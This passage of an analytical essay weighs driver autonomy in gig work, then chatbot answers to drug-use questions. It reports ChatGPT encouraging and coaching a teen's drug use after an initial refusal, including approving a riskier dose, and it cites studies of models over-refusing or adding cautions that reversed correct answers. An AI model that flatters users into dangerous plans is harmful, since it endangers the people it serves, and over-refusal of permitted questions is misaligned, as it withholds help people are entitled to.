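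The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit with no stake in the dispute, surveyed 10,348 American adults in August 2021. Among those who had recently worked through a gig platform, 65% saw themselves as independent contractors and 28% as employees. Pew's sample was much better, but Pew asked people how they saw their current status, not what status they wanted, and the survey covered all kinds of platform work.

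Both surveys also count each worker once, regardless of their hours. Fong estimates that about a fifth of American ride-hailing drivers work more than 35 hours a week. A majority of drivers can therefore oppose a change that most full-time drivers support. Reporting full-time and part-time drivers separately would show whether they disagree.

Surveys found that most drivers did not want to be employees, yet drivers' groups had campaigned hard for AB5. Legal scholar Veena Dubal tried to explain this in *An Uber Ambivalence* (2020). From interviews and fieldwork with these groups in California, she concluded that the activists themselves were ambivalent. They had little power against the companies and were uncertain about what would follow. One driver in the study, Kevin Banks, had been a unionized carpenter for 25 years before an injury and the recession, and started driving for Lyft in 2013.

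Dubal's explanation fits people who dislike parts of employment but see it as their best way to get leverage. Her sample came from organized drivers, however, so it cannot show how common that view is among people who drive a few hours a week and never attend a meeting. She was also not a neutral observer, since she had earlier worked as a lawyer trying to persuade San Francisco taxi drivers to seek employee status, as Williams recounts in *Veena Dubal on Employee Status in the Gig Economy*.

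### What flexible hours are worth

*The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2017) relied on what drivers did instead of what they said, using hourly records for about 197,000 Uber drivers in the United States between September 2015 and April 2016. The method depends on the reservation wage, the lowest pay for which a driver would work in a particular hour. If a driver works when expected pay is $15 an hour but stays at home when it is $25, and other factors are equal, their reservation wage must have changed.

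A driver's gain from an hour's work, which economists call surplus, is the pay minus the reservation wage, the least the driver would accept for that hour. Suppose the pay is $20 an hour, and a driver would work for $10 in the morning but, with children at home, for no less than $30 in the afternoon. If the driver can choose, they work one morning hour and gain $10. If they must work an hour in both the morning and the afternoon, or not at all, they earn $40, which is the least they would accept for the two hours, so they gain nothing.

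The researchers estimated how each driver's reservation wage varied, then calculated what would happen if pay stayed the same but schedules became less flexible. The table shows medians across drivers. The last column shows the extra pay the median driver would need to be as well off as with free choice of hours.

| Schedule | Hours per week | Surplus per week | Pay rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
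| Free choice every hour | 15.3 | $154 | none |
| Hours chosen at the start of each day | 7.1 | $49 | 54% |
| Hours chosen at the start of each week | 2.5 | $12 | 178% |
| Eight-hour taxi shifts, chosen day by day | 3.1 | $19 | 179% |
| Same weekly schedule for a month | 0 | $0 | not reported |

Free choice of hours was worth about 40% of drivers' total pay. Full-time drivers valued it too. Among the 10% who drove the most, at least 37 hours a week, surplus averaged $513 under free choice and $126 under taxi shifts. Most of the value came from being able to respond to unpredictable events, so a part-time job with fixed hours would be a poor substitute.

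The study had close ties to Uber, which supplied the data and employed one author. Chen was a former employee who still held stock options. Uber could check how the paper presented confidential information but could not dispute its findings. The estimates describe people who had already chosen flexible work, so they probably overstate what it would be worth to others. The estimated surplus also depends on costs as drivers perceive them. If drivers underestimate wear on their cars, the work is worth less to them than estimated.

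A larger problem is that none of the schedules in the table represents employee status. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary workers can usually call in sick, and their calculations hold pay constant, although a change in the law would alter it. The study is strong evidence that drivers would lose a great deal if they had to work shifts, but it does not show that employers would have to impose shifts.

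### Whether employment requires shifts

The Massachusetts attorney general sued Uber and Lyft in 2020 for treating drivers as contractors. WBUR (2024) reported that the case depended on the state's ABC test. An Uber executive testified that drivers and riders were both the company's customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Executive Says App Is a Service for Drivers, Not Employer* (2024). An opinion article in CommonWealth Beacon said that the companies' lawyers dropped the argument about flexibility during the trial, and that no state or federal employment law forbids flexible hours for employees.

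As the state's lead expert witness, Weil could examine years of internal data that the companies had to hand over. He accepts that people like to control when and where they work, but he objects to how the companies use this preference, which he says has benefited the companies more than drivers. Chen and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Uber does not limit how many drivers can be online, so extra drivers push down what each one earns, and low and uncertain pay follows from the freedom to work at any time. Uber has plenty of cars available and does not pay for the hours they stand idle.

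Weil's position also calls for caution. He joined the attorney general at the press conference announcing the lawsuit, and his article includes only what he had said in open court, so readers cannot check the confidential data. No judge ruled on his evidence. The trial ran from May 13 to June 3, 2024, according to the settlement published by the Massachusetts Attorney General, and the two sides settled later that month. Uber and Lyft agreed to pay $175 million and to guarantee drivers $32.50 an hour for time on trips. The settlement kept drivers as contractors, and the companies withdrew their support for a ballot measure like California's, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

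Weil and Chen can both be largely right. Drivers may value flexible hours highly, and no law would take those hours away. But drivers cannot count on keeping them if companies would respond to employee status by introducing shifts. An employer that owes the minimum wage for waiting time has good reason to limit how many people wait. New York City provides a partial test. In 2019 it introduced a pay floor that took account of idle time but left drivers as contractors. Lyft and then Uber began to lock drivers out of their apps when demand was low. Drivers lost some flexibility without becoming employees, which suggests that the loss comes from paying for idle time rather than from employee status itself.

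Other places have separated protection from fixed schedules more successfully. *Serf-ing the net* notes that Uber drivers in Britain now have "worker" status, which lies between employment and self-employment. They get holiday pay and a minimum wage, and still choose when to log on. But Uber counts their working time only from the moment they accept a trip, so the hardest part of the conflict remains, because the time they spend waiting for a trip doesn't count.

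The evidence therefore suggests that many drivers are rejecting employment as a package. They may want sick pay and a fair hearing before a suspension, but still refuse employment if they expect to lose control of their hours. Some believe that the law requires employees to work shifts. This is a mistake about a relevant fact, which on Feinberg's account makes their refusal less voluntary, and correcting it would take better information. Drivers who expect the company to choose their shifts may be right, and their prediction would change only if the company made a binding commitment on hours. A useful survey would include separate questions about each protection, then questions about employment with and without such a commitment.

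### Adaptive preferences

A preference can be suspect even if it isn't based on a mistake. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He argued that these preferences form when people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have, and he distinguished this from deliberately learning to live with one's circumstances. The fox's opinion of the grapes is a poor reason to deny them to him, since he would have wanted them if he could have reached them.

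Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and injustice in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Her examples include Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less than the men earned and with no prospect of promotion. She did not protest, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum concluded that a just society must secure certain basic capabilities for everyone rather than simply give people what they currently prefer.

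Ride-hailing drivers could have adapted in a similar way. In *Driving Freedom, Navigating Neoliberalism*, Dubal drew on archives and fieldwork in the San Francisco taxi industry to argue that new ways of organizing work had changed how American workers saw themselves. A driver who has given up hope of a secure job may come to value being "my own boss" partly because it makes insecurity easier to bear. This differs from the preference in a later case about chatbots, which is created by using the product.

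In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warned against applying this diagnosis too freely. People with few options often make sensible trade-offs between them, and an outsider who sees only the result may wrongly conclude that their judgment is damaged. Khader considers a preference suspect when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. Even then, she recommends working out a response with the people concerned, who usually know things about their situation that an outsider doesn't.

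Her warning applies well to drivers. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that low-paid retail workers often cannot choose their hours, which employers change from week to week. A parent who turns down such a job to drive for Uber may want security as much as anyone but be unable to get it on acceptable terms. Banks's case is also a useful check on the theory. He spent 25 years in a union, so he had plainly known a secure job. If he had doubts about employee status, inexperience of it would be an unlikely explanation.

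Khader's last condition suggests testing drivers' objection by offering them employee protections and the freedom to choose their own hours. If they stop objecting, they were objecting to the trade-off between the two. If they try the arrangement and still refuse it, the case for calling their preference adaptive becomes much weaker. Either way, the claim that drivers have adapted needs evidence about those drivers beyond their poverty.

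### Europe's rules on algorithmic management

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) deals with employee status and algorithmic management separately. It presumes that a person is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Neither the label in the contract nor the driver's preference decides the matter, and a national authority that suspects misclassification must act even if the driver has not complained. A driver who wants to stay self-employed therefore needs a platform that gives up enough control for that status to be accurate.

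Many platform drivers would stay self-employed. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that the European Commission estimates platforms misclassify about one in five of their workers. The rules on algorithmic management matter more for those who would stay self-employed, because most of the personal data protections in them apply regardless of employment status.

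Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about a person's emotional or psychological state or private conversations. They may not collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work, or use data to predict whether someone will join a union or take part in collective action. They may not infer traits such as ethnicity, migration status, religion, disability, health or sexual orientation. Platforms may compare a driver's face with the driver's own stored photograph where other law allows it, but may not search for a match in a database of many people.

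A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Drivers can ask for an explanation of automated decisions and discuss them with a contact person who has authority to deal with the matter. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Drivers can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed a driver's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or offer compensation if correction is impossible. These deadlines can conflict, since a driver who requests a review on the tenth day may not get a reply until after the deadline for correction has passed.

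Suspensions are a serious risk for drivers. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to remove drivers. However, the directive's right to review does not cover self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation. They must rely on that regulation's own complaints procedure.

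One protection can also block another. The directive, like China's draft rules, could require a human decision for each automatic log-off, because it treats any limit on access to work as restricting an account. Using a wristband to detect a driver's exhaustion might break the ban on inferring someone's health, even if the driver had asked for the wristband.

### Rights that drivers cannot waive

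No article lets an individual driver sign these protections away. The reason, according to the directive's preamble, is that drivers' consent to data processing "cannot be assumed to be freely given". Platforms have so much more power that drivers often cannot refuse without damaging their position. Platforms should therefore not rely on consent as their legal ground for processing drivers' data. They can still process it on other lawful grounds, such as needing it to pay a driver for a completed trip, unless Article 7 forbids it.

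One can argue for making such rights unwaivable without assuming that drivers cannot judge their own interests. If waivers were valid, a platform could put one in its terms of service or send the best trips to drivers who accepted it. Almost everyone would then sign, including those who valued the right. Waivers also affect other drivers. A driver who gives up a minimum wage can undercut those who keep theirs, which is the collective-action problem in the example of the two delivery riders. And a driver's conversations with colleagues include the colleagues' words, so one driver's consent could not cover the whole conversation.

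The obvious objection is that the rule overrides people who are free to refuse. According to the same preamble, most platform workers have another job or source of income. Someone with a salaried job who drives on Saturdays can turn down a bad request for data far more easily than someone who drives to pay the rent, but the directive treats their consent the same way. It would also stop a driver with epilepsy from letting the platform use health data to avoid assigning them long night trips. But an exception for drivers with other income would be awkward to run, because the platform would have to investigate drivers' finances to decide whose consent counted.

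The case for making the rights to an explanation and a human review unwaivable is strong, because they interfere very little with anyone's freedom. Drivers who do not want an explanation or a review need not ask, and they pay only whatever share of the cost the company passes on to them. The case is weaker for employee status as a whole, which changes pay, tax and possibly hours for everyone it covers, including people who would be worse off. The case for bans on data falls in between, since they can block a use the driver wants. A device that warned only its wearer and sent nothing to the platform would avoid much of that problem.

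The directive gives groups more freedom than it gives individuals. Member states may let unions and employers agree on different arrangements for health and safety, or for consulting workers, as long as they respect the overall protection of workers. Collective agreements may also add more specific protections to the rules on transparency and human review, but the directive does not let them relax the data bans in Article 7. A union can refuse an offer with less risk than a single driver, so its consent is better evidence of what drivers want, at least if it represents people who disagree with its leaders.

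### Adoption after the December 2026 deadline

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. On the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. France's labor minister had said the country would be late.

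The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and drivers usually cannot enforce it against a private company until their country writes it into national law. On deadline day the Commission urged member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

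Some of the pressure for stronger laws comes from workers. Fourteen Greek delivery workers' unions asked their government for stronger protections in October (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform*). Unions elsewhere feared that governments would use the new EU directive to weaken existing rights (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*), although the directive forbids this. Germany's upper house of parliament suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supported the idea because it would prevent platforms from using subcontractors. Riders who already work for a subcontractor may have employee status on paper, so for them the dispute is about which company owes them their rights.

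The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted its first convention on platform work in 2026. The convention will bind only the countries that ratify it. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify it as a global minimum.

### Bargaining without employee status

In November 2024, Massachusetts voters approved Question 3, a ballot measure that gave ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively without making them employees. American labor law does not protect union organizing by contractors, and competition law can treat their joint demands on pay as price-fixing. The measure addresses this by having the state supervise the bargaining. The App Drivers Union won certification in May 2026 and can now negotiate for drivers across the state, who number 70,000 according to the campaign. California passed a similar law in October 2025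 and Illinois in August 2026, according to Fong.

Bargaining lets drivers press for higher pay, sick leave or a hearing before deactivation while insisting on choosing their own hours. Under the rules, an organization can represent all drivers once it has signatures from 25% of the more active ones. Any agreement then needs the state's approval and a majority vote among drivers who completed at least 100 trips in the previous quarter. This gives more influence to the people who depend most on the work, but someone who drives one evening a week may have to accept terms they had no vote on.

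Fong asks whether such laws merely legitimize the companies' business model, because drivers still lack an employee's minimum wage if negotiations fail. The Massachusetts settlement reduces that risk in one state, but its pay guarantee covers only time spent on trips. British Columbia instead changed its law in 2023 to make platform workers employees. About 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria then unionized, and in April 2026 they won the first contract of its kind in North America.

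Victoria's drivers have a legal minimum to build on when they bargain, while Massachusetts drivers have to win more of their protection through bargaining. But the Massachusetts drivers can decide for themselves how much flexibility to give up for that protection. Their union could hold a vote on whether to accept a limit on the number of drivers online in exchange for pay while they wait, a choice the surveys left out.

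## Chatbot refusals to answer questions about drug use

In a refusal, a chatbot declines to give all or part of what a user asked for. People who ask about drugs don't get to vote on this limit, whereas a drivers' union can hold a vote among the drivers a proposed limit would bind. Complaining in public about a refusal may also mean admitting to a crime.

In November 2023, Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old in California, asked ChatGPT how much of a widely sold drug would give him a strong high. He said he wanted to avoid an overdose and had found little information online. ChatGPT replied that it could not give guidance on using substances and directed him to a health care professional. Nelson typed "Hopefully I don't overdose then" and closed the tab, according to chat logs described in SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026). Over the next eighteen months, ChatGPT came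 to answer his questions about drugs in detail, often with encouragement. Nelson died of an overdose in May 2025.

The refusal contained nothing that would have made Nelson safer, and some of the later answers were more dangerous than a refusal. A good rule for questions about drug use has to avoid both unhelpful refusals and dangerous answers.

### Harm reduction

Harm reduction means reducing the damage from a risky activity without requiring the person to stop. For example, health services exchange used syringes for new ones or provide methadone in place of heroin. Research supports both practices, according to *What Is Harm Reduction?*, a fact sheet from IAPAC, an association of HIV care providers.

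The fact sheet lists principles from the National Harm Reduction Coalition, an American advocacy group. Services should accept that drug use happens and work to limit its harmful effects. They should offer help without judgment or coercion, and measure their success by people's health and quality of life, not only by whether they stop using drugs. People who use drugs are the "primary agents" in reducing the harm, and they should "routinely have a real voice" in the programs and policies that serve them. The Coalition also warns against minimizing the danger of drug use, so a chatbot that encourages it also violates these principles.

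A flat refusal conflicts with most of this list. It makes help conditional on not using drugs, withholds information from the person who can best act on it, and treats a question about avoiding an overdose as a request for permission. A refusal that names a local service conflicts less, since the person still gets some help.

In Mill's bridge example, the official should warn the walker of an uncertain danger and then let him cross. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a drug leaves people free to take it but gives them no warning. A soft paternalist cannot easily defend this, because someone who takes the drug after a refusal makes a less informed choice than someone who got an accurate answer. The best defense is that refusals prevent injuries, either by deterring people from taking the drug or by sparing them wrong answers.

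Whether refusals protect people depends partly on where they go next. Stigma and fear of prosecution keep many people who use drugs away from clinics, so they turn to websites and online forums. Websites cannot tailor advice to the person asking, and forums depend on volunteers who may be asleep when someone needs a quick reply. A chatbot is available at any hour and costs little or nothing, but this helps only if its answers are accurate.

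### How accurate the answers are

Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on *HRIPBench*, a three-task benchmark of 2,160 questions, each paired with a reference answer and the evidence for it. They drew the material from four harm-reduction sources and used one of OpenAI's smaller models to turn most of it into questions.

| Task | Questions | What the model must provide | Result without reference material |
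|---|---|---|---|
| Safety boundaries | 1,638 | Yes or no, with a reason (for example, whether it is safe to drive after taking a drug) | 59% to 89% correct |
| Quantities | 372 | A number with a unit, such as how soon an effect begins | Often under 60% correct |
| Combined substances | 150 | A risk level for taking two substances together | Risk usually overestimated, sometimes severely underestimated |

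On the yes-or-no questions, most models erred toward caution. GPT-4.1's yes answers matched the harm-reduction source 96% of the time, but the model answered no to 22% of the questions whose answer in the source was yes. The weakest model, which was specialized for medicine, answered no to most questions. Giving the models relevant passages from the sources raised the best scores to about 95%.

Models sometimes made answers less safe by adding a cautious phrase, such as "under medical supervision", that reversed the correct answer. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini rated a combination as low risk under careful supervision, although the source called it dangerous. Someone asking a chatbot at home is unlikely to have medical supervision. When the models had the reference passages, these severe underestimates disappeared, but the models underestimated the risk in more cases overall.

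Numerical answers were the least accurate, often below 60% even when the researchers allowed a margin of error. A wrong amount is more serious than a wrong figure for how long withdrawal lasts. One of the researchers' examples is debatable, because the source gave only a minimum and the model's figure was above it. They were still right to worry about a model suggesting a higher amount to a stranger whose health and tolerance it could not check.

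A friendly tone can hide such errors. Clinicians in a 2024 study often rated AI answers to questions from Reddit recovery forums as warm and of high quality, according to Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans*. But Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health, who co-wrote the study, said it also found answers that gave wrong helpline details or endorsed withdrawal at home when medical supervision was essential.

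### How often models refuse

In *HRIPBench*, refusals were a smaller problem than errors. When the eleven models were not given the reference passages, they gave usable replies to between 88.5% and 100% of the questions. Some of the missing replies were not refusals. For example, Google's Gemma 3 answered only a third of the questions about quantities, mostly because it returned blank text. Wang and colleagues had also told each model that the questions concerned harm reduction and what form its answers should take, which an ordinary user would seldom do.

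In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested models under conditions closer to ordinary use. In July 2025 they put twelve questions to four models, using new accounts and default settings. The questions concerned filters that remove impurities and bacteria from injected drugs, common problems among people who inject, and services in the Australian state of Victoria. They scored the replies out of 60 against advice from established harm-reduction services.

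Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and ChatGPT-4o scored 77%, while a version of DeepSeek R1 scored 22% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 18%. Gemini and ChatGPT answered every question, but DeepSeek and Llama refused to answer when asked how to use a filter. DeepSeek replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request."

DeepSeek also advised against filters, calling them unreliable and unsafe, when they greatly reduce the risk of serious complications. Someone who followed this advice and still injected would be in more danger than before. The high scorers made mistakes too. For example, ChatGPT-4o recommended unsuitable equipment.

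Referrals varied just as widely. Gemini and ChatGPT gave contact details for services in two regional towns, while Llama suggested services in Melbourne and DeepSeek cited an American public health agency. A refusal is much less harmful if it includes the phone number of a nearby service that can answer the question.

The scores do not measure refusals directly, because the rubric assigned zero to both missing and completely wrong information. The scorers knew which model had written each reply, and they asked no follow-up questions. The twelve questions covered a narrow topic, so the results are weak evidence of how chatbots answer questions about other drugs.

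The DeepSeek model in this study appears to be the same one that gave usable replies to 97% of the questions in *HRIPBench*. The difference in results probably comes from the topic and from the instructions that Wang and colleagues supplied. If so, a model's refusal rate means little without the questions and setting used to measure it.

*Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) reports higher refusal rates from a test of older models on 512 scientific prompts, 86% of them about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the prompts, Grok-2 20% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 10%, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all. But some of these prompts asked how to make drugs or increase their potency, and a model can refuse those without conflicting with harm reduction. None of the three studies tested a model released in 2026, so their figures don't measure how often current chatbots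 refuse.

### Sam Nelson's conversations with ChatGPT

Nelson's logs contain failures that would not appear in a test made up of single questions. In February 2025 he asked whether he could safely combine two drugs, and ChatGPT firmly said no. After a short exchange in which he called the amount more moderate, it gave him specific instructions. On another occasion he suggested taking more of a drug next time, and ChatGPT approved this more dangerous plan by praising his "good harm reduction instincts".

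Two weeks before Nelson died, someone using his account reported that he had taken an extremely large overdose. ChatGPT correctly called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours its replies drifted back toward advice on using drugs. Nelson asked about a worrying symptom but said he did not want to hear about the dangers. ChatGPT mentioned a possible cause, then reassured him that the effect was probably temporary.

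Craig Smolin, a toxicologist, told SFGATE that he could not have answered that question without discussing the dangers. A user's stated preference should carry less weight here than in a choice about tone or length. Someone who asks not to be worried may be asking for comfort, and leaving out the warning means they decide what to do next with less information.

On Nelson's last night, ChatGPT warned him that a combination was dangerous but still suggested it for his symptoms, with a condition about what else he had taken. The toxicology report showed that he had not met that condition, so his death did not result from following the advice exactly. Still, a careful adviser would have asked what he had taken before suggesting anything. Smolin considered the failure to ask such follow-up questions a central problem with medical advice from AI.

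Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2026. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license. The family's lawyers say in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT failed to recognize signs that Nelson was dying and did not tell him to seek medical attention.

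In the complaint, Nelson's family blames the design of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) reports that the family alleges OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to about a week and loosened its written rules on drug questions. ChatGPT had stored a note that Nelson had a "severe" substance use disorder, and the family says the chatbot used this to personalize its advice when it should have directed him to professional help. His messages rose from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400.

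These allegations come from one side, and the logs don't fully support some of them. One of the family's lawyers said ChatGPT gave no basic warning that the combination could be fatal. But SFGATE found that ChatGPT had called the combination dangerous, and PPC Land reports that the complaint itself quotes an earlier warning, in the same conversation, about how people stop breathing. The family's stronger point is that ChatGPT warned Nelson and then suggested the combination anyway.

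OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, the company added that ChatGPT was not a substitute for medical care and that OpenAI was working with clinicians to improve its safeguards. Withdrawing that version protects future users from it, but does not show that its replacements handle a conversation like Nelson's any better. OpenAI had acknowledged in an August 2025 blog post that parts of a model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation grows longer.

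PPC Land reports that the family wants the court to require safety warnings, hard-coded refusals to answer questions about illicit drugs, and an automatic end to conversations during medical crises. A hard-coded refusal would have prevented the coaching, at least where it worked. But the chatbot had already refused to answer Nelson in November 2023, and Nelson went looking for answers again. That first question was about a widely sold drug, so a rule limited to illicit drugs might not have covered it.

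When a chatbot ends a conversation in a crisis, the timing also matters. If ChatGPT had closed the chat after telling Nelson to get emergency help, it would have spared him ten hours of worsening advice. But closing the chat as soon as it detected an overdose might have kept him from seeing the warning.

### When an answer does less harm than a refusal

Answering a question about drug use is better than refusing when it leads to less expected harm, which is the chance that the person takes the drug multiplied by the harm per use. In an invented example, 95% of people who get an answer take the drug, with a 0.6% chance of serious harm per use. After a refusal, 90% take it, with a 1% chance of serious harm because they know less about the risks. Multiplying gives 0.57% after an answer and 0.9% after a refusal, so answering is better in this case.

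The expected harm is 0.95 × 0.006 = 0.0057 after an answer and 0.90 × 0.010 = 0.0090 after a refusal. For every 10,000 people who ask, answering leads to 33 fewer cases of serious harm than refusing (57 rather than 90), even though 500 more people take the drug.

This assumes that the answers are correct. Now suppose that a wrong answer raises the chance of harm to 0.030 per use.

| Response to 10,000 people | People who take the drug | Cases of serious harm |
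|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 9,000 | 90 |
| Answer, always correct | 9,500 | 57 |
| Answer, wrong 10% of the time | 9,500 | 80 |
| Answer, wrong 20% of the time | 9,500 | 103 |
| Answer, wrong 40% of the time | 9,500 | 148 |

If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, the expected harm from answering is 0.95 × (0.006 + 0.024*w*). This is less than the expected harm from refusing, 0.0090, as long as *w* is below about 14%.

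In this example, correct answers would lead to less harm than refusals even if they encouraged drug use, which people who favor refusals often worry about. If everyone who got a correct answer took the drug, there would be 60 cases of harm, compared with 90 after refusals. Refusing would lead to less harm than answering correctly only if it persuaded more than 43% of people not to take the drug. The accuracy of answers and the kind of errors they contain matter much more than whether they encourage drug use. A wrong answer that exaggerates the danger may leave the user no worse informed than a refusal would. If the chance of harm after such an answer were 0.010, answering would still lead to less harm than refusing until about 87% of answers were wrong. However, people who notice the exaggeration may ignore the next warning.

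Most of the models tested in *HRIPBench* answered between 11% and 18% of the yes-or-no questions wrongly, and many of those errors were on the side of caution. The models were often wrong on more than 40% of the questions about quantities, where an error can be fatal. This difference in error rates supports a chatbot that explains dangers, warning signs and when to call for help, but declines to give amounts until it can do so reliably. The 14% threshold comes from invented numbers and should not be used as a standard.

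A good referral can also make refusing less harmful than answering. If the refusal sent people to a service that lowered their risk to 0.006 per use, refusing would lead to 54 cases of harm, compared with 57 from answering. The service would have to be open and willing to talk to them, so it was a serious shortcoming that Llama suggested Melbourne services to people in other towns.

These quantities are hard to measure. In *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions for substance use disorders*, de Vries and Schaub (2026) found that the benefits of large language models were still largely theoretical or limited to controlled and retrospective studies. They knew of no study that had evaluated such models as dedicated harm-reduction tools within addiction care. A trial could compare answers, refusals and referrals by tracking what people did next, though researchers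 could not ethically give anyone advice they knew to be dangerous.

Companies also have a reason to give more weight to harm from answering than to harm from refusing. A bad answer leaves a written record that a family can take to court, while a refusal leaves much less evidence against the company if the person then guesses and overdoses. A firm that wanted only to limit its liability might therefore refuse even when answering would injure fewer people.

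### What the calculation leaves out

The comparison treats each question as a single decision, but advice that makes each use safer can increase total harm if it leads to more frequent use. Suppose someone would take a drug ten times a year with a 0.006 risk of harm each time if a chatbot answered their questions, and five times a year with a 0.010 risk if it refused. The expected number of harmful events a year would be 0.06 with answers and 0.05 with refusals. This concern is not only theoretical, given Nelson's 1,400 messages a month.

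One way a chatbot's answers could increase drug use is by encouraging it. A chatbot can describe a risk accurately and still praise the user's plan, suggest music for the occasion or offer to help with the next one. Users who want information don't need any of this, so they would lose almost nothing under a rule against encouraging drug use. Such a rule is much easier to justify than a rule against answering. The next section covers how users experience refusals in conversations about distress.

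The user's condition can also change during a conversation. Someone may be sober and able to weigh risks while planning a weekend, but after taking several substances they meet few of Feinberg's conditions for a voluntary choice. A soft paternalist then has good reason to stop helping with plans and ask about symptoms, but no reason to withhold emergency advice, which is most useful to someone in that state.

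Minors need to be considered separately, because Mill excluded children from his principle. A company has a stronger case for refusing a 14-year-old's question about getting high than an adult's. But a 14-year-old whose friend has become unresponsive needs the same emergency advice as anyone else. Age limits also have to work. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found that the guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens were not working as promised. By SFGATE's account, Nelson was already 18 when he first asked ChatGPT about drugs, so a working age limit would not have covered that question.

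The total number of cases also doesn't show who is harmed. In the example with correct answers, the 500 people who take the drug only because they got an answer account for about three of the 57 cases. Answering makes those people worse off, though it protects many more. Harm-reduction workers generally accept that tradeoff, but a parent whose child was one of the three might not.

Some users would claim the information even if adults as a group would be safer without it. On Mill's second argument, an adult who wants to know the risks of a drug is entitled to decide for themselves. Dworkin's question of whether users have a right to the information then matters, and a public health service probably owes it to them more clearly than a private company does. In either case the claim is to accurate information, so a chatbot that does not know a safe amount respects the user more by saying so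 than by making up a figure.

### What people who use drugs have asked for

The International Network of People Who Use Drugs has serious doubts about AI advice, although the principle of a "real voice" might seem to favor fewer limits. Lana Durjava, its communications lead, told Filter that AI pools information from many sources and can reach conclusions too general for a particular person. She also objected that AI cannot feel responsible for the consequences of its advice, which can be fatal. She wanted humans to monitor AI, which she said "cannot be left to simply churn out replies", and people who use drugs to take part at every stage, from planning to evaluation.

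Durjava speaks for an organized network, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice alone at night may want something different. Nelson, for example, pressed for direct answers and fewer warnings. But Durjava's objections are hard to dismiss as paternalism from outsiders, because her network is made up of the people the safeguards are meant to protect. The limits she described apply mainly to the companies and services that offer the advice. She did not ask for flat refusals, and users would still be free to ask.

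Kaixuan Wang, who led the work on *HRIPBench*, also wrote the doctoral thesis *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities* (2026). The research began with a workshop for harm-reduction practitioners, researchers and a moderator from online communities of people who use drugs. Wang then interviewed moderators and went on to develop a prototype that gave harm-reduction information. Expert moderators said it offered more effective support than the automated tools already on Reddit. The evaluation also found risks that called for clear limits and human oversight.

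Moderators read many questions from users and know where forums fail them, so they are well placed to judge such a tool. But their approval does not show that users would approve or that the tool reduced harm. Wang leaves it to future research to develop systems grounded in the perspectives of people who use drugs.

The developers of Drugbot, a chatbot from the British charity Cranstoun and the digital health company Substancy, have gone further in letting users shape the product. They first restricted it to professionals, then released a public version in December 2023 with an anonymous feedback channel. Users asked for easier access to local support, and the developers added a service finder. Drugbot avoids questions about buying or making drugs and does not independently give guidance on medical detox. It directs people to human help when it detects risks such as overdose. This approach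 is closer to Durjava's position than either a flat refusal or a chatbot that will discuss anything. However, developers can learn little about people who tried a tool and left from the feedback of those who kept using it.

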